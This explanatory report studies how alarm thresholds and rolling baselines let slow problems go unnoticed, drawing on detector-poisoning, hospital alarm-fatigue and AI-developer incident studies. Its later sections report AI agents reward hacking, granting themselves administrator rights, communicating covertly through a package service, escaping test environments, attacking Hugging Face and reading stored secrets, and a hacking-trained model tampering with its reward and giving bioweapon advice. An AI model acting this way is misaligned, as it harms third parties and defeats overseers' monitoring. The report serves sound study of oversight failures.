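The researchers tested four schedules for adding junk traffic, which increased average traffic on the targeted links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. They then simulated floods on each of the network's 144 routes and measured how many the detector missed. Without junk traffic, it missed 3.67%. After three weeks of 5% growth it missed 50%, and after three weeks of 15% growth it missed more than 70%. An attacker who poisoned only one week needed to increase traffic by about 18% to make the detector miss 50%.

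The detector had some chance of detecting the preparation itself. On the three slower schedules, it rejected only about 5% of the junk each week. On the 15% schedule, it rejected much more at first, but the rate fell to the same level after about a month because the detector had by then been trained on enough contaminated data. Similarly, a rolling score is most likely to raise an alarm near the beginning of a steep ramp.

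These tests used simulated traffic that followed the same pattern every week apart from the attack. The researchers had six months of real traffic, but it changed so much that the detector worked inconsistently from week to week even without an attacker. They point out that the detector can't distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. Operators of a training run have much the same difficulty telling learning from cheating.

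This result carries over to reward hacking only in part. The attacker chose the junk traffic to distort the baseline, whereas a model that finds a loophole is normally just earning reward, so it should distort the baseline less efficiently. The junk traffic was also preparation for a sudden flood, while gradual hacking is itself the harm. The retraining loop does carry over. If operators build each new baseline from whatever the last detector passed, misses become examples of normal behavior. The study is good evidence that this can ruin a detector within a few updates, but its weekly percentages don't show how many training steps it would take.

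### Robots with drifting sensors

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) tested reinforcement learning agents under slow change. The agents controlled four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant). For each robot, a separate neural network predicted the next sensor readings from the current readings and the robot's action. A large prediction error suggested that something had gone wrong.

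Each test episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong began adding an error to the velocity-related readings that grew steadily at one of 16 rates. One type of detector compared the smoothed prediction error with its average during the normal steps, another tracked its variance, and the third checked whether it exceeded the 95th or 99th percentile of the prediction errors from those steps. Each combination of settings ran for 80 episodes.

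All three types of detector missed almost all drift below a certain rate and detected almost all drift slightly above it. This boundary depended on the settings, and for HalfCheetah it ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004 per step among versions of the first detector. A formula that Hong fitted to these results implies that doubling the detector's threshold raises the slowest detectable drift by about 35% for HalfCheetah and about 155% for Ant. The average size of the prediction error did not predict where the boundary would be.

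Hong's baselines were fixed, so this result does not demonstrate what rolling baselines do. A drift that keeps growing should eventually pass a fixed threshold, so the boundary probably exists because a slow drift had only 700 steps to become large enough. A short training run limits detection in the same way, and a rolling baseline would also limit the gap between the current value and the baseline.

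The Hopper robot often fell before any detector could react. At a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell after 25 steps on average, and no detector raised an alarm because the detectors needed about 50 steps of data after the drift began. Hopper is unstable and fell in about half of the episodes even with almost no drift, but HalfCheetah and Ant did not have this problem. Reward hacking rarely ends a run so abruptly, but a hack could still become common during training before a slow detector has enough evidence.

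None of the detectors flagged an error that rose and fell in a regular wave. Hong attributes this to the ups and downs canceling out. But the wave never exceeded its stated intensity, while the steady drift could grow to 700 times that figure by the end of an episode. Because the comparison was uneven, the result is weak evidence that intermittent hacking would go undetected.

The study also helps explain why operators abandon fixed baselines. When there was no drift, CUSUM still raised false alarms more than 95% of the time because the normal prediction error changed over time.

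The study is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the agents had finished training, the fault was in their sensors, and the signal was prediction error rather than reward or a monitor's flags. The result most likely to carry over is that a small difference in the speed of a change can determine whether it is almost always detected or almost never detected.

### Retraining can help or hurt

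Rolling baselines sometimes improve detection. *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of maintaining detectors for computer systems: never updating them after the initial training, retraining them on all the data so far, and retraining them on a sliding window that dropped the oldest data.

The study used 67 records of traffic to Yahoo services and 17 records of server activity at Amazon, all with labeled anomalies. Retraining was weekly for the Yahoo data and daily for the Amazon data. The table gives precision first and sensitivity second. The autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and flags whatever it reproduces badly. The spectral method flags points that stand out after a mathematical transformation of the whole series.

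| Detector and data | Never updated | Full history | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, Yahoo | 38%, 49% | 42%, 53% | 46%, 59% |
| Autoencoder, Amazon | 37%, 44% | 37%, 46% | 45%, 48% |
| Spectral method, Yahoo | 28%, 36% | 19%, 23% | 17%, 23% |

For the autoencoder, the sliding window gave the best results on both datasets, reducing the share of false alarms and finding more of the real anomalies. The spectral method got worse without its old data, while its decline with the full history was not statistically significant. Whether a moving baseline helps therefore depends on the detector as well as the data.

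Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues also tried retraining the autoencoder only when a separate test detected a change in the data. With a sliding window, this gave nearly the same precision as retraining on a schedule, but sensitivity on the Yahoo data was 55% instead of 59%.

These results support updating a stale baseline and count against the idea that refreshing one only hides problems. But they don't measure how updating affects the detection of slow hacking. The researchers scored the detectors on finding individual anomalous points at the moment they occurred, and didn't test for a trend that builds up over several updates. They also removed labeled anomalies from the autoencoder's training data. A developer can't remove a hack that nobody has noticed, so it stays in the data and helps define what is normal.

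### Comparing a model with its predecessor

A developer who tests each new model only against the previous one is using a rolling baseline with a window of one generation, even if no software computes it. With $W = 1$, the formula for the gap gives $s$, so the comparison shows only one generation's change, however much has built up before it. A habit such as the goblin mentions can therefore look modest at each release.

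Suppose an unwanted behavior becomes 40% more common with each new model, and the developer investigates only if its rate has at least doubled. If the developer compares each model with the previous one, it will never investigate, although after five generations the behavior will be more than five times as common as it was at the start. If the developer had compared each model with the first, it would have investigated at the third successor, when the rate was 2.7 times the original.

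## What has research on alarm fatigue found?

Most research on how people treat unreliable alarms concerns hospitals, where the problem is usually called alarm fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), a review of 32 publications, found no agreed definition of the term. Some of the publications use it to describe staff reacting to alarms late or inadequately, while others use it to describe staff turning alarms off or lowering the volume.

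When a nurse ignores an alarm, that is fatigue in the ordinary sense. A colleague may still notice the alarm, and an investigator can find it in the log. Changing the settings is a recalibration and may be quite sensible, but if the nurse raises the limit, readings between the old and new limits no longer trigger an alarm for anyone to notice.

The evidence on alarm fatigue is thinner than the size of the literature suggests. Michels and colleagues found 27 ways of measuring it, 16 of which were questionnaires, and only two of the studies were laboratory experiments. Much of the evidence therefore consists of nurses' reports of how they feel about alarms, which may not reflect how many emergencies they miss.

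### A month of alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms: 1,154,201 for heart rhythm, 612,927 for a vital sign outside its limits and 791,632 for technical problems such as a noisy signal. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

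Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms of six important kinds against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. When pairs of the scientists rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

A few patients caused a large share of the alarms. One patient with a weak electrical signal accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, or 45%. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the others were false too. Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 while the alarm limit was 130, which set off 15,433 high-heart-rate alarms in a six-day stay. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised this patient's limit to 150.

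Many true alarms didn't call for treatment either. The nurse scientists confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, leaving out one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of these episodes lasted 30 seconds or longer, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

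This study is strong evidence about how many alarms staff face and how few are real. GE Healthcare, which made the monitors, funded the study but had no role in the analysis. The nurse scientists checked alarms but did not search the rest of the recordings for missed events, so the study doesn't give the monitors' sensitivity. It also didn't measure how the staff on duty responded.

### Answering alarms that are usually wrong

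In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation with the same number of students and the same design, Bliss (1993) found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the students' other work changed response rates only modestly.

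Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true and a person answers 25% of all alarms at random, that person misses three-quarters of the true ones and makes the right decision only 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who ignores every alarm.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested a wider range of alarm precision in four experiments with 256 people. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked the quality of containers. They had five seconds to decide whether to send each container back. In every condition, the system caught 80% of bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers changed only how common bad containers were, so that the precision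 of the alarms was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The students practiced with feedback, and then the researchers told them the true figures.

By the second block of 100 containers, students in the 10% group answered only about 16% of alarms, while those in the 70% and 90% groups answered almost all of them. The detector was equally good in every group, so its hit rate alone would have been a very poor predictor of how many bad containers people stopped.

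Individual students differed greatly, which the averages don't show. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms and 16 answered some and ignored others. The remaining three, one in each group, answered almost every alarm.

Ignoring the alarms was partly a sensible response to the payment scheme. Students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, so at 10% precision, answering an alarm lost 1.6 points on average and ignoring it gained 1.6. Outside the experiment, missing a real problem is seldom only as bad as making a wasted check. If it is 100 times as bad, answering is the better choice whenever precision is above about 1%. A nurse may therefore be less likely to ignore an alarm for a stopped heart than the students were to ignore theirs.

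In the second experiment, people could check an alarm against other data before deciding, although checking took time away from their other task. Being able to check greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect (the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones). Making the check more laborious didn't change that, but adding another task affected how people responded. A reviewer of training alarms can usually open a flagged rollout and read it, so the cry-wolf effect should be weaker there than in the first experiment, at least while reviewers have time to look.

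False alarms can also slow people down. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues measured how quickly people responded when different shares of the warnings were true. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary, most responses were quick when at least 39% of warnings were true, but people were clearly slower at 25%.

More recent experiments on warnings for drivers suggest that the kind of error matters as well as the number. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), early warnings helped people detect hazards about 400 milliseconds sooner, even when only 80% of the warnings were reliable. In a second experiment, where the errors included false alarms, the warnings did not help at any level of reliability. How common hazards were also differed between the two experiments, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

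### Missed alarms and deaths

The best-known hospital case is a patient's death in 2010, which Drew and colleagues recount. The patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

*Harm From Alarm Fatigue* (Pelter and Drew, 2015) describes a death that followed a change in alarm settings. A 54-year-old man with kidney failure and a probable heart attack had a heart monitor that kept sounding alarms for "low voltage" and a stopped heart. A nurse checked him several times and found him well each time, and the doctor on duty also looked at him and wasn't concerned. They then silenced all of his alarms, and nobody checked him for about four hours. When the nurse came to take his morning vital signs, he had been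 dead for some time.

Both clinicians were right about the alarms they checked. Pelter and Drew suggest that moving the monitor to a stronger signal might have prevented the false alarms without silencing the real ones. Staff suspected a fatal heart rhythm, but the cause of death remained unclear, so it is uncertain whether an active alarm would have saved the patient.

Cases like these show that alarm fatigue can contribute to deaths, but not how often it does. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) studied the problem more systematically, using 396,011 alarms recorded in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones. An increase of 128 alarms per hour was associated with a one-second increase in the time taken to confirm high-severity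 alarms. For low-severity alarms, an increase of only 4.8 per hour was associated with the same delay, so 128 more per hour would correspond to about 27 seconds if the relationship stayed linear.

Staff kept answering the most severe alarms quickly when the load rose, which is fairly reassuring about emergencies. But they became slower to answer minor alarms, and early signs of a gradual problem are more likely to come as minor alarms. Being busy may also have contributed to the delay, since a department with more alarms probably has more patients to treat.

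### Wider limits and longer delays

Hospitals have often tried to reduce alarms by widening limits and lengthening delays, which operators of training runs also do. The most quoted figure comes from *Physiologic Monitoring Alarm Load on Medical/Surgical Floors of a Community Hospital* (Gross, Dahl and Nielsen, 2011), an analysis of stored alarms from 4,104 patients on ordinary wards in Arizona. Gross and colleagues calculated that raising the upper heart-rate limit from 120 to 130 beats per minute would remove 52% of high heart-rate alarms, and raising it to 125 would remove 35%.

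Reviewers examined 265 of these high heart-rate alarms in a sample of 30 patients and judged all of them true, meaning that the heart really was beating that fast. The higher limit would so remove true alarms on the assumption that staff didn't need to know about them. Gross and colleagues had not tested that assumption, and were still working out how the new limits related to treatment and to patients getting worse.

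In *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization*, Welch, Kanter and colleagues (2015) used 94,575 hours of data from 3,430 patients to simulate many combinations of alarm limit and delay. The delay is how long a blood oxygen reading must stay below the limit before the system sends an alarm. The table shows how many low blood oxygen alarms they projected per patient per day.

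| Oxygen limit | 20-second delay | 40-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 28.8 | 17.5 |
| 85% | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| 81% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Moving from the top left to the bottom right would remove 98% of the alarms. Welch and colleagues, who worked for a company that makes monitors, say they did not assess whether the suppressed alarms were for events that needed action.

Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire adopted wide alarm limits, which Power and Wong describe in *For Improving Patient Safety and Reducing Nuisance Alarms*. By default, an alarm was triggered when blood oxygen fell below 80% or the heart rate went below 50 or above 140. The alarm sounded at the bedside after 15 seconds and reached the nurse's pager after another 15. Nurses could adjust the limits by up to 10% of the patient's baseline, and doctors could order other settings. The hospital aimed for one false positive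 per patient per shift and no undetected severe deterioration.

Calls to the hospital's emergency response team and transfers to intensive care both fell. These are much better measures than a count of alarms, because missed deterioration would probably have led to more emergencies. Power and Wong attribute the improvement to fewer nuisance alarms. But the hospital introduced the limits as part of a program to monitor patients continuously, so the extra monitoring could explain the improvement. The figures also don't count missed cases directly or show whether narrower limits would have caught more.

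Fidler, Pelter and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, criticize hospitals for widening alarm limits, which lowers sensitivity, "without follow up data on safety". This criticism applies fully to the two calculations above but only partly to Dartmouth. It also applies to much of the newer research. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that researchers rarely measured patient outcomes. None was a large randomized trial at several hospitals.

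One of the nine did set out to test safety. On a children's ward, changing the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15% cut the alarms that needed no action by up to 43%, reportedly without making patients less safe. In another, alarms became more frequent after staff set limits for each patient. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review from November 2026, cites a study in which training that included individual limits reduced both false alarms and alarm fatigue. That benefits nurses, but it doesn't show how many problems the new limits hid.

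### How nurses change limits in practice

Fidler and colleagues also examined how nurses in the five San Francisco units adjusted heart-rate limits. Nurses changed the limits for 51% of the 337 patients who had heart-rate alarms, making the first change after a median of 17.9 hours. They made it sooner for patients who had more alarms per hour. This is some evidence that people adjust thresholds in reaction to alarms, as in the earlier calculation of how false alarms could push a threshold upward.

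But the changes were small. The median adjustment raised the upper limit by 5 beats per minute and lowered the lower limit by 1, and some adjustments made the limits tighter. The adjustments didn't significantly reduce the number of alarms. In one case, a nurse lowered the limit from 50 to 48 after two alarms, and another 41 followed over the next 2.6 hours. These nurses barely reduced their monitors' sensitivity and, if anything, many of them left poor settings in place.

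Jacques and Williams (2016), in *Reducing the Safety Hazards of Monitor Alert and Alarm Fatigue*, recommend setting limits around each patient's own normal values once there is enough data. For a patient with chronic lung disease whose blood oxygen is normally 88%, a doctor might lower the limit to 80%. The lower limit is sensible if 88% is the patient's normal level. If the patient was already getting worse when staff measured the 88%, the new limit counts part of the decline as normal, much as a rolling baseline does.

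### When fewer alarms catch more

The case for cutting alarms is that a monitor and the people who answer it work as one system. If the monitor flags a share $s$ of problems and people act on a share $r$ of its alarms, without knowing which ones are true, then

$$\text{share of problems caught} = s \times r.$$

A higher threshold lowers $s$, but it also raises precision, which can raise $r$ by more.

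Suppose a training run contains 1,000 hacks and 153,000 honest rollouts. The monitor starts at the setting from the earlier example, with 85% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. Its scores follow the same two bell curves. The operator raises the threshold until 70% of alarms are real. The response rates come from the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with "almost all" taken as 95%.

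| | Original threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks flagged | 850 | 334 |
| False alarms | 7,650 | 143 |
| Precision | 10% | 70% |
| Share of alarms answered | 16% | 95% |
| Hacks caught | 136 | 317 |

The monitor flags fewer than half as many hacks, but people catch more than twice as many. The earlier example had a similar result because the team had time to read only 1,000 flags, whereas the reviewers here have enough time but don't believe the alarms.

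The gain depends heavily on how many of the original alarms reviewers answer. If they answered 37% instead of 16%, the two thresholds would catch the same number of hacks, and if they answered all of them, the lower threshold would catch 850. People ignore far fewer alarms when they can check them, so reviewers who can read the rollouts may well answer more than 37%. The argument for fewer alarms is stronger in a hospital ward where nobody has time to investigate.

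### Why a slow decline may be different

The same change can make faint problems harder to catch. In the example, a typical hack scores 2.7 standard deviations above a typical honest rollout. Suppose a few hacks, too few to affect precision, score only 1 standard deviation above, perhaps because the model has only begun to cut corners. The monitor would flag 26% of these at the original threshold and 1.7% at the higher one. Given the response rates, people would catch about 42 of every 1,000 at the original threshold and about 17 at the higher one.

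The better response rate no longer makes up for the lost sensitivity. With these numbers, the higher threshold catches more of the hacks that score at least 1.8 standard deviations above honest rollouts and fewer of those that score lower. A test with only obvious hacks would again miss this loss.

A higher limit also delays the alarm more for a slow change than for a sudden one, as in the earlier drift example. If a patient's heart rate climbs by 2 beats per minute every hour, an alarm set at 130 sounds five hours later than one set at 120. Even an attentive nurse has no alarm to respond to during those five hours.

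The lower limit helps only if someone responds to its alarms. If it raised an alarm every half hour and a nurse had a 16% chance of answering each one, the chance of at least one answer in five hours would be more than 80%. But several students in the 10% group ignored nearly every alarm. If a nurse did the same, repeating the alarm would do little, and the five hours of earlier warning could be worth very little.

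Delaying an alarm affects the detection of slow changes differently from raising its limit. In one hospital's data, Welch and colleagues found that 71% of alarms for fast breathing would last no more than 30 seconds and 95% would end within two minutes. A decline that keeps a reading beyond its limit for hours would outlast a delay of either length. The risk of missing a decline is greatest while the reading moves back and forth across the limit, because each brief recovery would restart the delay.

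Fidler and colleagues want monitors to raise alarms on trends. They note that with a limit of 50, a fall in heart rate from 51 to 49 sets off an alarm although it probably means little, while an abrupt fall from 90 to 51 does not. Catching a slow fall this way would require measuring the trend over a long period, for the same reason that detectors that accumulate evidence over many steps do better than those that use one step at a time.

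### How far the hospital evidence applies to training

If a developer trains a model on the monitor's outputs, the model can get better at staying under the alarm limit. A patient's body doesn't adapt this way, so the hospital studies could make recalibration look safer than it would be in such a training run.

Clinicians also usually learn what happened to the patient. The man in the case that Pelter and Drew describe was found dead within hours of the decision to silence his monitor, and the hospital could connect his death to that decision. A developer whose monitor misses a hack may see only a higher reward. In the earlier calculation, the threshold rose most when operators discovered few of their misses, and developers probably discover a much smaller share of theirs than clinicians do.

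## Have AI developers set aside warnings that were real?

Yes, two of the largest developers have. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its reviewers had dismissed correct flags on training environments as false positives. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its staff had investigated a real alert and let the activity behind it continue. Developers rarely publish such accounts, which help show whether people who monitor AI systems make the same mistakes as hospital staff. Neither company has reported relaxing a numerical threshold after false positives.

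### Anthropic's dismissed flags

By spring 2026, soon after the Mythos Preview rollback, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than its systems could vet them. With people judging every flag, the company could no longer filter or fix reward hacks and misconfigurations as fast as they appeared.

Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Staff traced this to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the environments, and found other problems in code that had become messy.

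In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the software and the review process, while the owners of the environments tested and fixed their work. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Flagged environments could return to training only after they had been fixed and had passed review again.

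These environments were already in production, so the earlier review had either passed them or not reached them. Anthropic says human reviewers had dismissed some flagged environments as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. Other flawed environments got through without being flagged.

Anthropic doesn't say how many correct flags its reviewers dismissed or why, how long the environments stayed in training, or whether the dismissals came before or after the freeze. The reviewers may have been overloaded, since flags were arriving faster than people could deal with them. But Anthropic is also tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, which suggests that the old criteria were too loose and could have led even an unhurried reviewer to dismiss a correct flag.

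Someone reviewing environments should be much slower to assume that a flag is false than someone reviewing rollouts. In the earlier example, fewer than 2% of the monitor's alarms were correct, because only 0.1% of the rollouts were hacks. If 10% of environments are flawed, about 65% of the same monitor's alarms are correct. The 65% is only an illustration, since Anthropic hasn't published the accuracy of its review, but a reviewer who expected as many false alarms as in rollouts would dismiss many correct flags.

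Wrong dismissals can also distort later tuning. Suppose the review raises 100 flags, of which 65 are correct, and the reviewers dismiss all 35 false ones and 15 of the correct ones. The recorded precision will be 50% instead of 65%, which gives an operator who relies on the records a reason to raise the threshold. The records will also list the 15 flawed environments as sound. If someone later tests a better detector against past decisions, its correct flags on those environments will count as false positives.

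### What a missed flag can cost

To test what could happen without its protections, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to reward hacking. In some, monitoring had caught a model hacking during a real training run, and in the others, a quality review had found that hacking was possible. The model was a variant of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's later assessment of its own security incidents.

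The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to take potentially harmful actions to do so. In simulations where another language model simulated the computer systems, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other simulated systems, including ones belonging to third parties. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on an earlier version of the model, from before this training, and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version suggests that the added training caused the behavior.

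One simulation was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, with a task that the model could not complete honestly. The hacking-trained model carried out the attack in 38% of runs (error bar roughly 26% to 52%), while the rate was 0% for all eight production models. An error bar that wide suggests about 50 runs. With 50 runs, a model that attacked 5% of the time would have about an 8% chance of scoring zero, but eight such models would be very unlikely to all score zero. Anthropic made the exploits easy on purpose, so the test measures willingness to attack rather than skill.

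This is good evidence that reward hacking learned in flawed environments can lead to serious misbehavior elsewhere. A missed flag can therefore do harm beyond the one bad environment and the rewards it gives out. But the experiment used 80 hackable environments together, so it doesn't show how much harm comes from missing one. A production run also has many sound environments, and some of the environments Anthropic flagged in April had broken tasks rather than loopholes. Monitoring or review had also found the 80 environments, and those that nobody finds may teach a model something different.

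Flawed environments don't always make behavior worse as training goes on. In about 0.025% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos 5, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive actions on the grounds that it was in a simulation. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The model tried alternatives such as guessing large numbers of passwords or making up data. In the related tasks, the rate fell from about 0.65% early in training to about 0.14% late in training.

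Anthropic suspects that its heavy investment in checking environments prevented worse incidents, and that gaps in those checks may have contributed to those that occurred. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It shows what can happen when many environments are flawed, but Anthropic has not traced any incident to a particular dismissed flag.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

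OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during ExploitGym, an evaluation of their hacking ability. The first warnings came while OpenAI was training the models. The breach was not a case of reward hacking growing over a training run, because evaluations don't train the model.

OpenAI's technical report dates the first message between agents to May 12. The agents were supposed to work separately, but during training they began using an internal service that supplied software packages as a message board, leaving notes there for one another. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. The report doesn't say how seriously the team took this or whom it told.

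On June 27, a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning of its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

OpenAI gives no reason for this decision. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, criticizes the report for containing essentially no reasoning by employees. One possible explanation is that staff expected suspicious activity from an evaluation that asks models to exploit security flaws. If so, the setting made a real warning look normal, much as a contaminated baseline would. No public evidence shows that earlier false alarms influenced the decision.

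The agents' heavy use of the service made it fail late on July 4, and another alert went off on July 5. This time, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had internet access again and had set up a new message board.

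According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board on July 5, or did not see why it mattered. Yet one team had seen an agent using it in May, and responders had linked it to the evaluation on June 27. The company had enough information to see a pattern, but different people had different parts of it, and a more sensitive detector would not have fixed that.

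The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13, about two weeks after the June alert. Stopping the evaluation on June 27 would probably not have prevented the attack, because it came from runs that OpenAI started on or after July 7. To prevent it, the alert would have had to lead to a wider investigation or a longer pause.

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving internal accounts. Staff began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later, and in that time agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, and it disclosed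 the link publicly the next day.

The technical report concludes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), goes further and says they "should have". It also says the causes included weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings.

This history depends mostly on OpenAI's own account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based almost entirely on transcripts from July 7 or later. It did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's investigation, or check the claims in OpenAI's report. METR reports that after the evaluations resumed, more than 50 agents found the new message board within a few hours of its first message, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. The problem was growing too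 fast at that stage for a detector built for slow changes to have had much advantage.

### Monitors that were not running

Before the incident, OpenAI used language models to check the chain of thought in many of its major reinforcement learning runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations that led to the breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's systems failed to alert the researchers conducting the evaluation. The June alert had gone to security responders instead.

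OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July may have been less effective, because the company later used hindsight from its investigation to get better at catching this kind of behavior. An earlier page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the response to the June alert gives some reason to doubt that.

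OpenAI may have known about the gap in its monitoring. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives about inadequate monitoring of new models during testing. The employees said the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees were anonymous, though the newspaper had seen messages. If their account is right, OpenAI set aside a warning about its monitoring as well as the alerts its monitoring produced.

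Anthropic had a similar gap in its monitoring. In four incidents, Claude models accessed real systems belonging to other organizations during cybersecurity evaluations that should have had no internet access. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

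After finding that incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven evaluation runs, and no others as severe. That is about one serious run for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. The first scan was deliberately broad, so this ratio is not a fair measure of an alarm's precision, but no team of people could have read that many transcripts.

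### What OpenAI's training had rewarded

The part of the OpenAI disclosure that relates most clearly to slow exploitation is about the training before the evaluation. OpenAI went back through the chain of thought from training runs that contributed to the main model behind the attack and found that cheating had increased over those runs. In one run, agents increasingly probed and exploited the systems around them, especially when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken.

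Some of this behavior earned reward. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, gained access to the original and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular update time through an interface that couldn't set the time. It gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. Both agents received a reward. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of its training make it difficult to guarantee that every task has an intended solution. Anthropic's reviewers were struggling with similar faults.

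Over one of the training runs, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but the rate of its more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. An alarm on the overall rate could easily have missed this change, whatever its threshold. OpenAI would have needed to track the serious cases separately, and it identified the pattern only after the breach.

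OpenAI doesn't say whether its monitors were running on these training runs at the time. Either they weren't, which would be another gap in coverage, or they missed the behavior, or people didn't act on the flags. The retrospective findings are strong evidence that exploitation grew during training, but they can't show that tuning an alarm hid it.

### Different failures

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on one need different remedies, so the table separates them for both companies.

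| Case | Type of failure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dismissed environment flags | Reviewers wrongly judged correct flags to be false | Number, duration and reasons |
| Anthropic's unflagged environments | The detectors missed flawed environments | Number, and whether a lower threshold would have caught them |
| OpenAI, late May | A team saw the behavior, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about it or see its importance | How seriously the team took it and whom it told |
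| OpenAI, June 27 | Staff confirmed the activity but judged it not serious enough to stop the evaluation | Reasons for the decision |
| OpenAI, July 5 | Staff treated the alert as serious but did not understand the full problem before restarting | Why knowledge of the message board did not reach the leaders |
| OpenAI's July evaluations | Chain-of-thought monitoring was not running | Why these evaluations were not covered |
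| OpenAI's earlier training runs | Unclear: no monitoring, missed behavior or flags without action | Whether monitors were running and what they flagged |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations | Most had no real-time monitoring | How much of the activity the sampled reviews covered |

Only the first case is a documented example of people mistaking real warnings for false positives. When the responders made the June 27 decision, they knew the activity was real, so the outcome that day could have been the same even with a detector that produced no false positives.

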